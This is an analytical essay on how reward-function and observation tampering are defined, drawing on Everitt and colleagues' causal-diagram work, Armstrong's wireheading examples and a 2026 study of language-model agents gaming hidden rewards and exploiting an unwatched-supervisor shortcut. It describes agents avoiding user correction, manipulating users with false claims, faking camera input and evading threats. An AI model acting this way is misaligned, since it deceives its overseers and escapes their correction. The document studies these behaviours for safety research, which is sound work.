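An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. It delivers the diamond, but the rock cancels the diamond out, so the intended reward is 0, the same as for an empty goal area.

In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues describe experiments in an environment based on the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid determine which objects earn reward, and the agent can push these words. The grid has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most by first pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to tamper. It received more reward than an agent designed not to tamper, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

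An agent can tamper with its reward function and end up with the intended one. In the game with parameter tiles, suppose the agent walks around the user and then steps once on each parameter. This changes the reward for diamonds from −1 to +1 and the reward for rocks from +1 to −1, so the implemented function now matches the intended one. From then on, the agent earns the most by delivering the diamond and leaving the rock alone. It has still tampered, because it influenced the reward function by violating both conditions. By contrast, an agent on its way to the user has the wrong reward function but has not tampered with it. The definition depends on how the reward function came to be as it is, so comparing the two functions at the end of the game cannot show whether the agent tampered.

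### Tampering by avoiding correction

The agent that walks around the user and delivers the rock leaves both parameters at their starting values. Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering because the agent avoided the user, who would otherwise have corrected the reward function.

In a causal model, an agent influences a variable if the variable's value would have been different had the agent acted differently, so an agent can influence something it leaves unchanged. By this standard, walking around the user and visiting the user both influence the reward function. To call only the first tampering, we need to know that the designer wanted the visit.

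Another game by Everitt and colleagues, from an August 2019 version of the paper, shows why this knowledge matters. Before the game starts, the user's values for diamonds and rocks are each set at random to −1 or +1. The agent can get a report of these values from an expert, who is always correct, or from a fool, who always reports +1 for both. A program called a reward model then uses the report as the reward function without checking it.

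Suppose again that there is one diamond and one rock, and that −1 and +1 are equally likely for each. After visiting the expert, the agent delivers only the objects that the user wants. On average that is one object, so the expected observed reward and the expected intended reward are both 1. After visiting the fool, the agent delivers both objects and observes a reward of 2, but the expected intended reward is 0, because each object is as likely to be unwanted as wanted.

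An agent that walks around the expert is avoiding correction, whereas one that walks around the fool is doing what the designer hoped. The expert and the fool both act on the reward function in the same way, by sending a report to the reward model. Only the expert's report varies with the user's values, and this difference appears in the causal model's probabilities. But to use this difference, the modeller must already know which node represents the user's values.

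The same version of the paper describes several other ways to influence feedback, most of them hypothetical. In one, an AI system runs a city and learns the residents' preferences through a web form. The system finds that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and soon approves all its own actions. The intended condition that fails is easy to identify here, since the designer meant the residents to fill in the form.

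In another example, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife. The user then asks for rocks, freely updating the reward function through the proper channel. The robot has tampered if the designer meant the feedback to be free of manipulation, but not if the designer only required that the user give it. To decide other cases, such as an honest but enthusiastic recommendation, the designer would have to say how much persuasion is acceptable.

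### What the causal paths show

Everitt and colleagues draw the model as a causal influence diagram with three time steps. The agent's first action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, which affects the reward $R_2$ directly and $R_3$ through $S_3$. The action can also affect both rewards through the reward parameter, along $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ and $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to \Theta^R_3 \to R_3$. Users generally care about the state of the world and rarely about the reward parameter itself, so Everitt and colleagues want the agent to earn its reward through the state.

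Some paths run through both the state and the reward parameter. The next parameter depends on the current state, so there is also a path $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta^R_3 \to R_3$. An agent uses this path when it walks to a parameter tile at one step so that it can flip the parameter at the next. So an agent that influences its reward through the state is not always doing its task.

The diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the implemented reward function because directed paths run from the action through the parameter to the rewards. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with this function. The agent would gain nothing by doing so if, for instance, the function already gave every state the maximum reward.

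We can check for incentives in the rocks-and-diamonds game by treating the three rows of the table as options in a single decision. The best option has both parameters at +1 and both objects in the goal area, for a reward of 2. If we keep both objects there but use the parameter values from either of the other rows, one object counts +1 and the other −1, so the reward falls to 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the parameters. If we instead keep both parameters at +1 but use the goal area contents from either of the other rows, only one object remains and the reward falls to 1. The agent therefore also has an incentive to influence the contents of the goal area. We can't tell from this test which of the two nodes the designer wanted the agent to influence.

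The test also doesn't distinguish tampering from correction. Suppose we fix the rock in place outside the goal area and build a wall around the parameter tiles, so that the agent can move only the diamond and only the user can change the reward function. The initial function gives −1 for a diamond, so the agent's best plan is to visit the user and then deliver the diamond for a reward of 1. If the parameters stayed as they would be without the visit, delivering the diamond would earn −1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its reward function, and it acts on this incentive by going to the user to be corrected, as the designer intended.

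The incentive to tamper also depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose delivering only the diamond leaves $n$ steps in which the agent earns 1 per step, and the extra walking needed to tamper and deliver both objects uses up $c$ of those steps. If the agent earns nothing until both objects are in place, tampering earns $2(n - c)$ instead of $n$, which is more only when $n > 2c$. For example, if the extra walking takes 10 steps, tampering earns more only when delivering the diamond alone would leave more than 20 steps of reward.

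The test also assumes that the agent understands how its environment works. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour in practice depends on its training algorithm, training data and random seeds. An agent that has never stepped on a parameter tile may not know what the tile does. But if it steps on the tiles a few times by accident, it may learn to predict the higher rewards that follow and then start to seek them out.

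### How the definition changed after 2019

The August 2019 version distinguishes three kinds of tampering: with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its input. The version that Everitt and colleagues published in *Synthese* in 2021 has only two, tampering with the reward function and with its input. Preventing the user from giving feedback was an example of feedback tampering in the 2019 version, while the 2021 version classifies avoiding the user as reward-function tampering.

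The 2019 version also defines reward tampering differently, as changing the objective to match reality, whereas the normal way to earn reward is to change reality to match the objective. It distinguishes tampering from user correction and from accidents by the source of the change. This test works well for an agent that rewrites its own reward program, but it is harder to apply to an agent that walks around the user, because the objective doesn't change. It is also hard to apply to the robot that talks its user into asking for rocks, because the user makes the change but the robot prompted it. Intended conditions resolve both difficulties, provided the designer has specified whether the agent may avoid the user or try to persuade them.

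The 2019 version also formally defines a tampering incentive, as "an actionable intervention incentive for control to change the value of a variable." "Intervention incentive" is the older name for value of control. It is "actionable" if the agent's decision can affect the variable, and "for control" if the variable affects utility other than by informing the agent's later choices. We can apply this definition without knowing what the designer wants, but it covers far more than tampering. By this definition, a robot that wants to deliver diamonds has a tampering incentive on the number of diamonds in the goal area, because it can change that number and the number affects its reward. The definition identifies tampering only if we apply it to a variable that we already want the agent to leave alone.

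The word "change" causes a further problem, because Everitt and colleagues distinguish wanting to change a variable from wanting to preserve it. An agent that avoids the user to keep its current reward function wants to preserve the reward parameter, but it also wants to change the feedback from the correction the user would have given to no correction. So it has a tampering incentive on the feedback but not on the reward parameter, although its reason for avoiding the user is the same in both descriptions.

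### What a standard Markov decision process lacks

Everitt and colleagues concede that a standard Markov decision process does not determine what counts as reward-function tampering, and this is easy to verify in the rocks-and-diamonds game. We can treat the two parameters as ordinary features of the state, alongside the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds. The reward is then a fixed function of this larger state. The agent has the same actions, rewards and optimal policy as before, but no reward function changes during the game. The parameter tiles are switches that determine which objects score points, and flipping one is a good move. In Baba Is You itself, players are supposed to solve the puzzles by pushing words around to change the rules.

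To identify tampering, the modeller has to add three things:

1. A division of the state into an implemented reward function $\Theta^R_t$ and the rest, $S_t$
2. An intended reward function $\Theta^R_*$
3. A set $C$ of intended conditions

The formula for the reward does not determine which parts of the state are the reward function's parameters. It multiplies each parameter by a number of objects and adds the results, so we could just as well call the numbers of objects the parameters and treat the values on the tiles as the rest of the state. Moving a diamond into the goal area would then change the reward function. The assumption that the reward function is private gives some reason to reject this division, since rocks and diamonds get in the agent's way and so affect the rest of the state. But the assumption is a simplification, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions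 may not satisfy it.

The intended conditions do not affect the agent's decision problem, because adding a pair to $C$ or removing one changes no probability or reward. Suppose the agent visits the user, then flips the rock parameter to +1 and delivers both objects. It observes a reward of 2 and has tampered. If the designer then decides that visiting the parameter tiles is acceptable, the same actions still yield a reward of 2 but no longer count as tampering.

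Unlike the conditions, the intended reward function can affect what happens, because the user acts on it when correcting the agent. But the agent does not need a separate node for it. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, a blog post, translates the 2019 model of learning from feedback into another model, in which the agent has a rule for inferring the correct reward function from its history of actions and observations. The environment in this other model represents both the environment and the user's reward function from the 2019 model. The post concludes that, from the agent's perspective, the user's reward function is essentially part of the environment. For example, an agent that visits the expert receives a report and acts on it, and it makes the same choices whether the modeller attributes the report to the user's intentions or to another fact about the grid.

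## How is tampering with observations defined?

A robot that tapes a photograph to its camera lens earns a false reward, even though the reward program still works as the designer wrote it. Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering separately. An agent tampers with the reward function's input if it changes how that input relates to the task-relevant features of the world, and the change goes beyond the variation the designer intended.

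### A model with modifiable observations

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the reward function receives an observation $O^R_t$ and the agent receives an observation $O^A_t$. Everitt and colleagues simplify by giving both the same observation $O_t$. They then add a parameter $\Theta^O_t$ that the agent can influence:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

The parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the task-relevant features of the state appear in the observation at time $t$. Observation tampering occurs when the agent influences this parameter so that it takes a value outside the intended range.

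The agent's first action can now affect the next reward in two ways. It can change the world, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, or change how the world appears, along $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. Because of the second path, a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its observations.

As with the reward parameter, the modeller has to decide which part of the world to call $\Theta^O_t$. In the August 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe $\Theta^O_t$ as the part of the full state that we interpret as the observation function, and $S_t$ as everything else. For the diamond robot, $S_t$ contains the positions of the robot and the diamonds, and $\Theta^O_t$ represents what is stuck to the lens. They warn that the environment may have no clear boundary between the two.

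Dirt that blows onto the lens isn't tampering, because the definition requires the agent to influence the parameter. Wiping the dirt off isn't tampering either, because it brings the parameter back into its range. But if the dirt happens to look like diamonds and the robot dodges the person who comes to clean the lens, the robot has tampered. The lens would have been clean had the robot stayed put, so the robot has influenced $\Theta^O_t$, much like the agent that walks around the user to avoid correction.

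### Reading the relationship through interventions

In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues define the relationship between features and input, "somewhat loosely", by the effect that intervening on a task-relevant feature at an earlier time step would have on the reward function's input. To find this relationship for the robot, we would place diamonds in the goal area or remove them, and see what the picture shows one step later.

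Suppose the camera's view consists of four tiles, all in the goal area when the robot faces it. The robot can cover any tile with a small picture of a diamond. The table gives the number of diamonds in the camera image after we set the real number to 0 or 1. In the third row, the fake diamond covers a tile that we leave empty.

| Camera | Image with 0 real diamonds | Image with 1 real diamond |
|---|---|---|
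| Clear lens, facing the goal area | 0 | 1 |
| Clear lens, facing away | 0 | 0 |
| One fake diamond, facing the goal area | 1 | 2 |
| Four fake diamonds, facing the goal area | 4 | 4 |

To define observation tampering, we have to compare the images themselves, not just how much they change when the real diamonds change, and we need the designer to tell us which relationships between diamonds and images are acceptable. Checking whether the real diamonds still affect the image isn't enough. Four fake diamonds stop them from affecting it, but so does facing away, which the designer presumably allows. With a single fake diamond, adding a real one still raises the count by one, exactly as it does with a clear lens, yet Everitt and colleagues count any fake diamond as tampering.

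### A turned head, a GPS bug and a picture

Everitt and colleagues use facing away as their example of permitted variation. If the agent and the reward function share a camera on the agent's head, the relationship between the world and the image changes whenever the agent turns. The intended range of relationships has to include these changes, because a robot that could never turn its head would be of little use.

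We can also model a turned head without changing $\Theta^O_t$. If $S_t$ includes the direction the robot is facing, the function $O$ already accounts for what the camera can see from there. This helps distinguish turning the head from putting black tape over the lens. While the robot faces away, the image shows no diamonds with or without the tape. When the robot faces the goal area, the tape still blocks the view. To tell the two cases apart, we therefore have to consider what the image would show in states other than the current one.

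In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The task-relevant feature is the car's location. Normally, moving the car from its garage to the destination would change the GPS reading. Once the car triggers the bug, the GPS reading is the destination in both places. An error of a few metres would also change how the reading depends on location, but a designer who chose GPS would expect errors of that size.

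Whether the car has tampered depends on how the bug works. If the car sends the receiver a malformed command that makes it report the destination wherever the car is, the car has tampered, because it has changed the relationship between its location and the reported location. But if the receiver has always reported the destination from one particular car park, a car that drives there and stops has changed only its location. This is gaming, because the car has exploited an existing flaw.

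The definition refers to task-relevant features instead of the whole state so that it covers cases like a robot holding a photograph of diamonds in front of a camera. The camera records the photograph faithfully, so the relationship between the full state of the world and the image is unchanged. If tampering were defined as a change in that relationship, the photograph would not count. Everitt and colleagues make this point in a footnote and conclude that the focus on task-relevant features is essential.

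If the relevant feature is the number of diamonds in the goal area, holding a photograph up to the camera counts as tampering, because the image no longer depends on that number in the usual way. But this feature is relevant only because the designer wants diamonds delivered. If a gallery built the same robot to hold photographs up to a camera for an online catalogue, the relevant feature would be which photograph is in front of the lens, and holding one up would be the robot's job rather than tampering.

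Even for the diamond robot, whether an action counts as tampering depends on the exact choice of relevant feature. Suppose the robot fills the goal area with glass replicas that look just like diamonds on camera. If the relevant feature is the number of real diamonds, the robot has changed how that feature relates to the image, which now shows diamonds when there are none. This is tampering if the change is outside the intended range, even though the robot never touched the camera. If the designer listed the relevant feature as the number of diamond-shaped objects, the image still shows that number correctly, and the robot has exploited a badly chosen feature without tampering. The robot's actions, the image and the reward are the same in both cases.

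### Rocks and diamonds with fake observations

Everitt and colleagues add observation tampering to their grid game about rocks and diamonds. The agent and the reward function get observations of only four tiles, up and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. The game also has two special tiles, $\Theta^O_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta^O_{\text{rock}}$. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond or a fake rock to one tile of the observation. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to part of a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

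Each of the four visible tiles can be clear, show a fake diamond or show a fake rock, which gives $3^4 = 81$ possible values for $\Theta^O_t$. Only the value with all four tiles clear is within the intended range.

The agent can deliver the only diamond by taking one step up and one step to the right. The table compares this with several ways of tampering. It assumes that the agent ends up where all four visible tiles lie in the goal area, and that each diamond in the observation gives a reward of 1 per step.

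| What the agent does | Observed reward per step | Diamonds delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Tapes on four fake diamonds, delivers nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Delivers the diamond, tapes one fake over an empty tile | 2 | 1 |
| Delivers the diamond, tapes on four fake diamonds | 4 | 1 |
| Delivers the diamond, tapes on four fake rocks | 0 | 1 |

Once the agent has four fake diamonds, delivering the real one earns it no extra reward, because the fakes cover the tile where the real diamond would appear. An agent that maximises observed reward over a long game will therefore collect four fakes and walk to the goal area, as Everitt and colleagues describe.

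The last three rows are tampering even though the agent has done its task. In the last row, the agent loses reward by tampering because the fake rocks hide the diamond it delivered. The definition depends only on what happens to $\Theta^O_t$, not on whether the agent gains by it or fails at its task. Because the parameter has a time index, an agent that adds four fakes and then clears them with a fifth visit has still tampered during the steps in between.

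### Shared and separate observations

An agent that covers its camera can no longer see where it is going. For the 2019 version of the game, which has nine visible tiles instead of four, Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should scout and memorise the route to the goal area before collecting its fakes.

We can quantify this disadvantage. Suppose that an agent with all four tiles covered finds the goal area with probability $q$, and that both plans leave the same number of steps for earning reward. Faking then yields an average of $4q$ per step and delivering the diamond yields 1, so faking yields more only if $q > 1/4$. An agent wandering at random on a large grid might have a $q$ below 1/4, but one that has memorised the route has a $q$ close to 1.

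In the diagram, the observation affects the reward directly, but it also informs the agent's next action through the information link $O_2 \to A_2$, so the agent has a reason to keep it accurate. That reason disappears once the agent no longer needs to see, for example when it has reached the goal area and only has to stay there.

If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see with the other. We then need one parameter for each camera, and no path runs from the reward camera's parameter through the agent's observation to its later actions. In the calculation above, $q$ becomes 1 for any agent that can see its way to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the overall incentive to tamper, even though a designer might well install a separate camera to protect the reward process from the agent. However, a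 separate camera may also be harder for the agent to reach.

Ring and Orseau noticed a similar difference between agents with a delusion box. Their reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as a separate part of each observation, so it can replace the reward with 1 and still receive information about the world from the rest. Their goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. To deceive itself, it has to replace those observations, and it then loses the information they gave it about the world.

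The need to see threats may only delay a goal-seeking agent's use of the delusion box. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can modify the agent's code, where an agent blinded by the box might miss a threat to its survival. They expect the goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal without the box or to reach a safe state first, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

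### Gaming and reward-function tampering

Observation tampering can count as a form of gaming, but some gaming involves no tampering. In the grid game, the reward depends on the most recent observation of the goal area. Suppose the agent delivers its diamond, sees it there and walks away, and then someone steals the diamond. As long as the agent doesn't look at the goal area again, it keeps getting a reward of 1 per step for a diamond that is gone. The agent has gamed the reward function without tampering, because looking elsewhere is permitted and the lens is clear.

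Researchers have classified the same environment as both reward gaming and tampering. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) introduced a set of small test environments. In one, which they classified as reward gaming, an agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted these environments for language models and labelled the same one "Observation/Reward Tampering".

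Both papers measure a hidden reward that reflects what the designers wanted and that the agent never receives. Çağatan and Zhao ran each of four models for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. The models saw the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the task.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
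| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. A gap alone does not show this, and to attribute the tomato gap to tampering, we also have to know what the bucket does. In another of their environments, the agent can take a shortcut that is punished only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28.09 there and a hidden reward of 13.39, a larger gap than with the tomatoes, although that environment has no bucket and the model altered no observations.

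Observation tampering is easier to distinguish from reward-function tampering when the reward function is a program. Everitt and colleagues point out that the program takes a string of bits as input, and we can run it on any string. If we save a set of images and the program later scores them differently, the program has changed. The relationship between the world and the image is harder to test because its input is a state of the world. To check the robot's lens the same way, we would have to put real diamonds in the goal area and take them out again.

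The two definitions also differ in form. The intended conditions for a reward function are pairs of states and actions, so an agent that violates them has tampered even if it ends up with the correct reward function. The intended range is a set of values for $\Theta^O_t$, so an agent may change the observation function by any means that keep it within the range at every step. A designer who objects to some of those means, such as a robot unscrewing its lens to clean it, would need to add a condition on actions.

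*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) keeps this division of reward tampering into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input, and treats gaming as another form of reward hacking.

The boundary is less clear when the reward function is a neural network that recognises images. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues mention research in which tape on a stop sign made an image classifier label it as a speed limit sign. They imagine a factory robot that puts coloured tape around the factory so that its reward function registers all the boxes as moved, and they list this as input tampering. But a person looking at the image would still see every box in its old place, so the image carries the same information about the boxes as before. The mistake occurs inside the network, which suggests gaming. However, the image does contain new tape,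 and a designer could declare any such tape outside the intended range.

### When a person is both camera and reward function

Suppose a person watches a robot hand on video and rates how well it grasps an object. The person replaces both the camera and the reward program, since they see what happened and decide how much it is worth. Ward, Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can influence them as well as inform them. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's behaviour through the person's preferences to the feedback, so the agent may have an incentive to manipulate those preferences.

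The hand could get a high rating without grasping anything in at least three ways:

- It hovers in front of the object, like the simulated hand that fooled its evaluator.
- It convinces the rater that hovering is just as good as grasping.
- It makes a quick, confident movement, and the rater has always given high ratings to confident movements.

In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues list the hovering hand as an example of input tampering. This fits if we count the rater's belief about the grasp as the reward function's input, because the belief no longer depends on the grasp as it should. If we count the video as the input instead, whether the example is tampering depends on whether the designer allows the hand to block the view. If the designer allows it, the agent has only exploited the rater's poor judgement, which is gaming.

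Convincing the rater changes how they score the same belief, so it may be reward-function tampering, like talking a user into asking for rocks. The confident movement changes neither what the rater can see nor how they judge it, so it is gaming. Ward and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person approves a language model's summary that sounds credible but misses key points.

Other influences are harder to classify. A post that makes a user emotional may change both what they notice in it and how readily they click "like". If the reward function were a program, we could rerun it on saved inputs to check whether the function itself had changed. A person shown the same post twice may remember it, get bored or work out why we are asking, so the test can itself change the reward function. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* describes reward-function tampering as creating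 false impressions for human observers, which on the account above would be closer to input tampering.

A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by giving observation and judgment to separate parts of the system. Balogh (2026) does this in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, using a small simulated world where a neural network has to bring people clean water when they ask for it. A "witness", which may be another network or a sensor, makes the person's condition observable. A fixed rule then grades what happened: 1 if the person gets clean water, 0.2 if the request goes unanswered too long, and 0 if anyone gets poisoned water. The witness doesn't set the grades, so falsifying its report is input tampering, while changing the grade for poisoned water would be tampering with the reward function. With a human rater, the designer would first have to specify which part of the rater's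 work is observation and which is judgment.

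## Can the graph alone tell tampering from doing the task?

We can't distinguish tampering from doing the task using the graph alone, or even using the graph together with every function and probability in the model. To apply either of Everitt and colleagues' definitions, we can answer some questions from the model, but the modeller or the designer has to answer the others.

| Question | Reward-function tampering | Observation tampering | What answers it |
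|---|---|---|---|
| What might the agent tamper with? | Implemented reward function $\Theta^R_t$ | Observation parameter $\Theta^O_t$ | The modeller's interpretation |
| Does the agent influence it? | Effect of actions on $\Theta^R_t$ | Effect of actions on $\Theta^O_t$ | Paths and functions |
| Would the agent gain by influencing it? | Incentive on $\Theta^R_t$ | Incentive on $\Theta^O_t$ | Paths, functions and the utility node |
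| What should the reward reflect? | Intended reward function | Task-relevant features | The designer |
| Which influence is acceptable? | Influence that respects the intended conditions | Influence that stays within the intended range | The designer |

Once the designer has stated the conditions or the range, we can calculate whether the agent has gone beyond them. But even what we can calculate from the model depends on how someone drew it. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations describe the effects of intervening on them. The choice of variables, however, is partly subjective. After a serious road accident, a traffic engineer might reasonably blame the design of the road, and a sociologist the pub near the highway. Similarly, we can test whether a robot's action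 changes its reward program only after deciding to give the program its own node.

### Relabelling the nodes

Earlier we considered an agent that can earn 1 through a node $X$ by choosing $a$, earn 5 through a node $Y$ by choosing $b$, or stay idle and earn nothing. Its best choice is $b$. We didn't say what $X$ and $Y$ represent, so we can interpret them in two ways. In both, the designer wants only diamonds.

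| | $X$ | $Y$ | Choosing $b$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Diamonds delivered | Points the agent writes into the reward code | Tampering |
| Diamond reading | Points from a scoring glitch | Diamonds delivered | Doing the task |

Everything we calculated about this agent is true in both readings. It has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ and on $Y$, and by Ward and colleagues' definition it intends to cause $Y = 5$. We can't tell from this whether the designer wanted the agent to act with that intention.

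The general argument has four steps:

1. A structural definition gives the same verdict on any two models with the same graph, node types, functions and probabilities.
2. The code reading and the diamond reading share all of these.
3. A structural definition must therefore classify $b$ as tampering in both readings or in neither.
4. But $b$ is tampering in the code reading and the task in the diamond reading, so every structural definition gets at least one of them wrong.

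We can make the same argument within a single model. Suppose $b$ also earns only 1, so that $X$ and $Y$ contribute equally to utility. Swapping $a$ with $b$ and $X$ with $Y$ then gives the same model. A structural definition must therefore classify $a$ and $b$ the same way, even if $a$ delivers a diamond and $b$ edits the code. This version also rules out definitions that use the size of the reward, such as one that treats the highest-reward option as suspicious.

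A missing path can still rule out tampering with the reward code, but only if we know which node is the reward code.

One could object that the model with $X$ and $Y$ is too crude. In a real system, diamonds and reward code have different causes and effects, and a definition might use these differences to tell them apart.

### Upstream, downstream, before and after

A measurement is downstream of the thing it measures. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that lower air pressure causes a lower barometer reading, but raising the reading does not raise the pressure. Similarly, diamonds in the goal area affect the camera's picture, but changing the picture does not move any diamonds. Perhaps the designer's target is always the upstream node, and an agent tampers when it gets its reward through a path that bypasses that node.

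This rule gives the right answer for the diamond robot, but not for the recommender system in *Agent Incentives*. There, the designers want the system to get clicks by choosing posts that suit the user's interests, not by polarising the user. If we leave out the robot's reward program and represent the photograph as a direct effect of the action on the reward, the two diagrams have the same shape.

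| | Diamond robot | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Middle node | Diamonds in the goal area | User's opinions |
| Utility node | Observed reward | Clicks |
| Path through the middle node | Delivering a diamond: wanted | Polarising the user: unwanted |
| Direct path | Taping up a photograph: unwanted | Showing relevant posts: wanted |

We can also give the two diagrams the same functions, so that in each one the agent chooses between earning 1 through the middle node and earning 4 directly. The rule would then classify the recommender that polarises its users as doing the task and the one that shows its users relevant posts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues state the designers' preference in words, but their diagram does not include it.

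Even when we know which node is the measurement, it usually has several causes, and the designer may care about any of them. A barometer reading falls when a storm approaches or when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, so people use barometers both to forecast the weather and to measure altitude. Suppose an agent steers a balloon and earns reward for a low reading. It can climb, or stay low and wait for a storm. Climbing is doing the task if the designer wants altitude but tampering if the designer wants to record a storm, and the reverse is true of waiting.

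Time order doesn't identify the target either. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, a tampering agent changes its reward function by stepping on a parameter tile, then collects reward by delivering a rock. But an agent that visits the user and then delivers a diamond also changes its reward function before collecting reward. We also can't assume that the earliest reward function is the intended one, because this game starts with a function that rewards rocks.

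A variable that affects only the reward isn't necessarily reward code, because some real achievements have no wider effects either. In a model of a chess game, for example, checkmate may affect only the score, and it is what the designer wants. Reward code can also affect more than the reward, which is why Everitt and colleagues have to assume that it is private.

### Would a more detailed model help?

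Philosophers have a similar problem with actual causation, the relation between a particular event and whatever caused it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call it the problem of isomorphism. In one of their examples, a homeowner goes on holiday during hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Their death depends on both in the same way, yet several philosophers count only the weather as a cause. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from such cases that a definition of actual causation "must involve more than just the structural equations".

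They add a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. When we ask what would have happened otherwise, we consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. If neighbours don't usually water each other's flowers, we ignore the possibility that this one did. If the neighbour had promised to water them, we would consider that possibility and could call the broken promise a cause. Two people who agree on every equation can therefore disagree about the cause if they rank the situations differently.

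The intended conditions in the definition of reward-function tampering have a similar role, since they too leave every equation unchanged. Halpern and Hitchcock allow normality to mean several things, including what is statistically common. Defining tampering as a statistically unusual way of getting reward would let us avoid asking the designer, but it would fail for the standard agent in the Baba Is You experiments, which quickly learned to tamper and then usually did so. Normality can also mean what people are obliged to do, but to apply this to an agent we would need to know what its designer, or someone else, required of it.

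Other philosophers want to solve the problem of isomorphism without norms. Jennifer McDonald argues in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that a stricter requirement for suitable causal models, called Evident Mediation, can do this. If two situations seem to share a model but call for different verdicts, the problem may be an unsuitable model rather than the definition.

The corresponding reply to the relabelling argument is that no suitable model would represent writing points into code and delivering diamonds in the same way. An accurate model would include the program, its input and its later outputs in the first case, and where the diamonds came from and how the agent moved them in the second.

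This reply weakens the argument from $X$ and $Y$, since the two detailed models would probably differ. But a difference between two models is not enough for a definition, which needs a feature that every case of tampering has and no case of doing the task has. Adding the program doesn't provide one, since we could relabel the program in the robot's diagram as a contract. We could add detail to rule out the contract, but another task might fit the new model. Relabelling small examples can't prove that there will always be another such task. A stronger argument would use two cases that match in every physical detail of the agent and its reward process.

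### The tester and the inspector

Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) describes such a pair of cases. In the first, developers build an AI and invite a person to help test it. The person is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether they press it. The AI tricks the person into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, Armstrong's term for what we have been calling tampering.

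Now suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers want to keep away from their research. They want the inspector to press the button and leave, so when the AI tricks the inspector, it is doing exactly what the developers wanted. Armstrong describes the two cases as "Same software, doing the same behaviour", but only the first is wireheading.

Armstrong explains the difference in terms of proxies. In the tester case, the button is a proxy for good behaviour, and the AI gets it pressed without behaving well. In the inspector case, the developers' real goal is to have the button pressed, so the button isn't a proxy for anything. He concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to some desired goal. He suspects that avoiding similar failures in other areas of AI safety, such as limiting an AI's impact or keeping it correctable, also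 requires at least a partial statement of what we value.

More recent definitions also depend on the intended objective. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes wireheading as manipulating the process that measures reward instead of pursuing the objectives the reward is meant to encourage. Armstrong's AI manipulates the person in both cases but neglects the developers' objective only in the tester case.

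The AI can reasonably be described as tampering with the inspector too, with the developers' approval, since the government presumably sent the inspector to find out how the AI behaves. But this description judges the AI by what the government wanted from the inspection rather than by what the developers wanted from the AI, so whether the AI is tampering still depends on somebody's goal.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, another reader gives the example of heroin addicts, who may see themselves as getting what they want while outsiders see wireheading. Armstrong mostly agrees but points out that addicts can at other times want not to take heroin. He says he has done things, such as reading the news, that he didn't want to do before, during or after. So even when people judge their own behaviour, it may not be obvious which of their wants to use.

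Armstrong has also criticised definitions that start from a specific causal diagram, including some of his own. Such a diagram might have one node for a quantity in the world and another for its measured value, with wireheading defined as changing the measured value without changing the quantity. Armstrong thinks this is correct as far as it goes but misses other cases. Suppose an AI is meant to raise the air pressure, and the diagram includes the world's barometers. Defining wireheading as interfering with the barometers would miss an AI that rewrites its own reward counter or threatens the people who decide its reward. His alternative definition, based on control of a narrow measurement channel, does not specify the channel in advance, but it still assumes an intended goal.

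This criticism only partly applies to Everitt and colleagues' definitions. They do not require the reward function to be a particular object, so a modeller who thinks of the counter, the wire and the people can include them in $\Theta^R_t$ or $\Theta^O_t$.

### Adding the designer to the diagram

The best reply to Armstrong is that his two cases seem identical only because the model leaves out the developers, whose goals are also facts about the world. We can represent the developers as a second agent, with their own utility node, in a multi-agent influence diagram.

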